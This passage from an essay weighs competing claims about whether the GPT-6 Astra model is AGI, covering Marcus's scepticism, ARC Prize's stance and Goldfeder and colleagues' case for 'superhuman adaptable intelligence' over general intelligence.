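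That definition would be easy to check, but one success would be poor evidence of ability. If a million agents each released an app, one might become a hit by luck. Optimization power is meant to correct for this by comparing the result with a baseline. Huang also has an interest in the answer, which doesn't make his claim false but is a reason to want someone else to run the test. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* reports that in the same post he called for 400,000 Nvidia processors to go online.

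### Those who say it is not

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, a post he called very tentative, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of current AI, described the model as impressive and probably a genuine advance. But he didn't accept success on ARC-AGI-3 as proof of AGI. He thought the key question was how robust Astra's new abilities were, and expected it to do best where answers are easy to verify and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He added that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks in a bet he made with the researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024.

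ARC Prize agrees with him about its own test. It calls Astra a major step but declines to call it AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, while much of the real world has neither.

Marcus co-wrote the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, so it is fair to judge his view by that standard. The definition requires a human level of ability in all ten areas, and strong results in mathematics and unfamiliar games cover only a few of them. Marcus is therefore right that the case for AGI is unproven, but without a profile for Astra, so is the case against it. His doubts about robustness are a prediction, made on launch day without early access to the model. Independent testers could check it by varying tasks that Astra usually completes and counting the failures.

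### Those who reject "general" as a goal

The computer scientist Yann LeCun and three colleagues think both sides are arguing about the wrong thing. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), they deny that human intelligence is general. They argue that people seem general to themselves because they can't perceive the tasks they are unable to learn. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history, is good at chess only compared with other people, and it isn't hard to write a program that beats him.

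Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain is general because it could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that people can learn only a tiny fraction of all possible tasks. Both claims can be true, because the first is about what a brain could learn in principle and the second is about what it can learn in a lifetime.

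Goldfeder and colleagues reject most existing definitions as inconsistent, impossible to satisfy or impossible to test. They call Chollet's inconsistent, for example, because he describes human intelligence as general only in a limited sense. They call Legg and Hutter's impossible to satisfy because no system with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. But this definition is a scale, which can be useful even if no system reaches the top. Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, but it doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's definition, which weights environments unequally.

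Their argument for specialisation doesn't depend on the theorem. A system with limited resources will usually do better at one task if it doesn't have to be good at everything else, and they conclude that the AI that folds proteins shouldn't be the one that folds laundry. The strength of this argument depends on how much the tasks have in common. Training on one task can improve performance on another, as they acknowledge, or it can make it worse.

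In place of AGI, they propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to outperform people at anything people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast it acquires new skills. This goal is hardly less general than the definitions they reject, since it still covers every human task. It also depends on which tasks beyond human ability count as useful, which they don't specify.

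Speed of adaptation is closer to a usable measure, but it needs a unit. Astra learned most ARC-AGI-3 levels in fewer moves than the typical successful player, so it already adapts faster than people in that one kind of environment if we count moves, but it is still far behind if we count money. Speed also doesn't account for what a learner already knew, so a model that had practised on similar games would look more intelligent on Goldfeder and colleagues' measure, while Chollet's formula would discount that practice.
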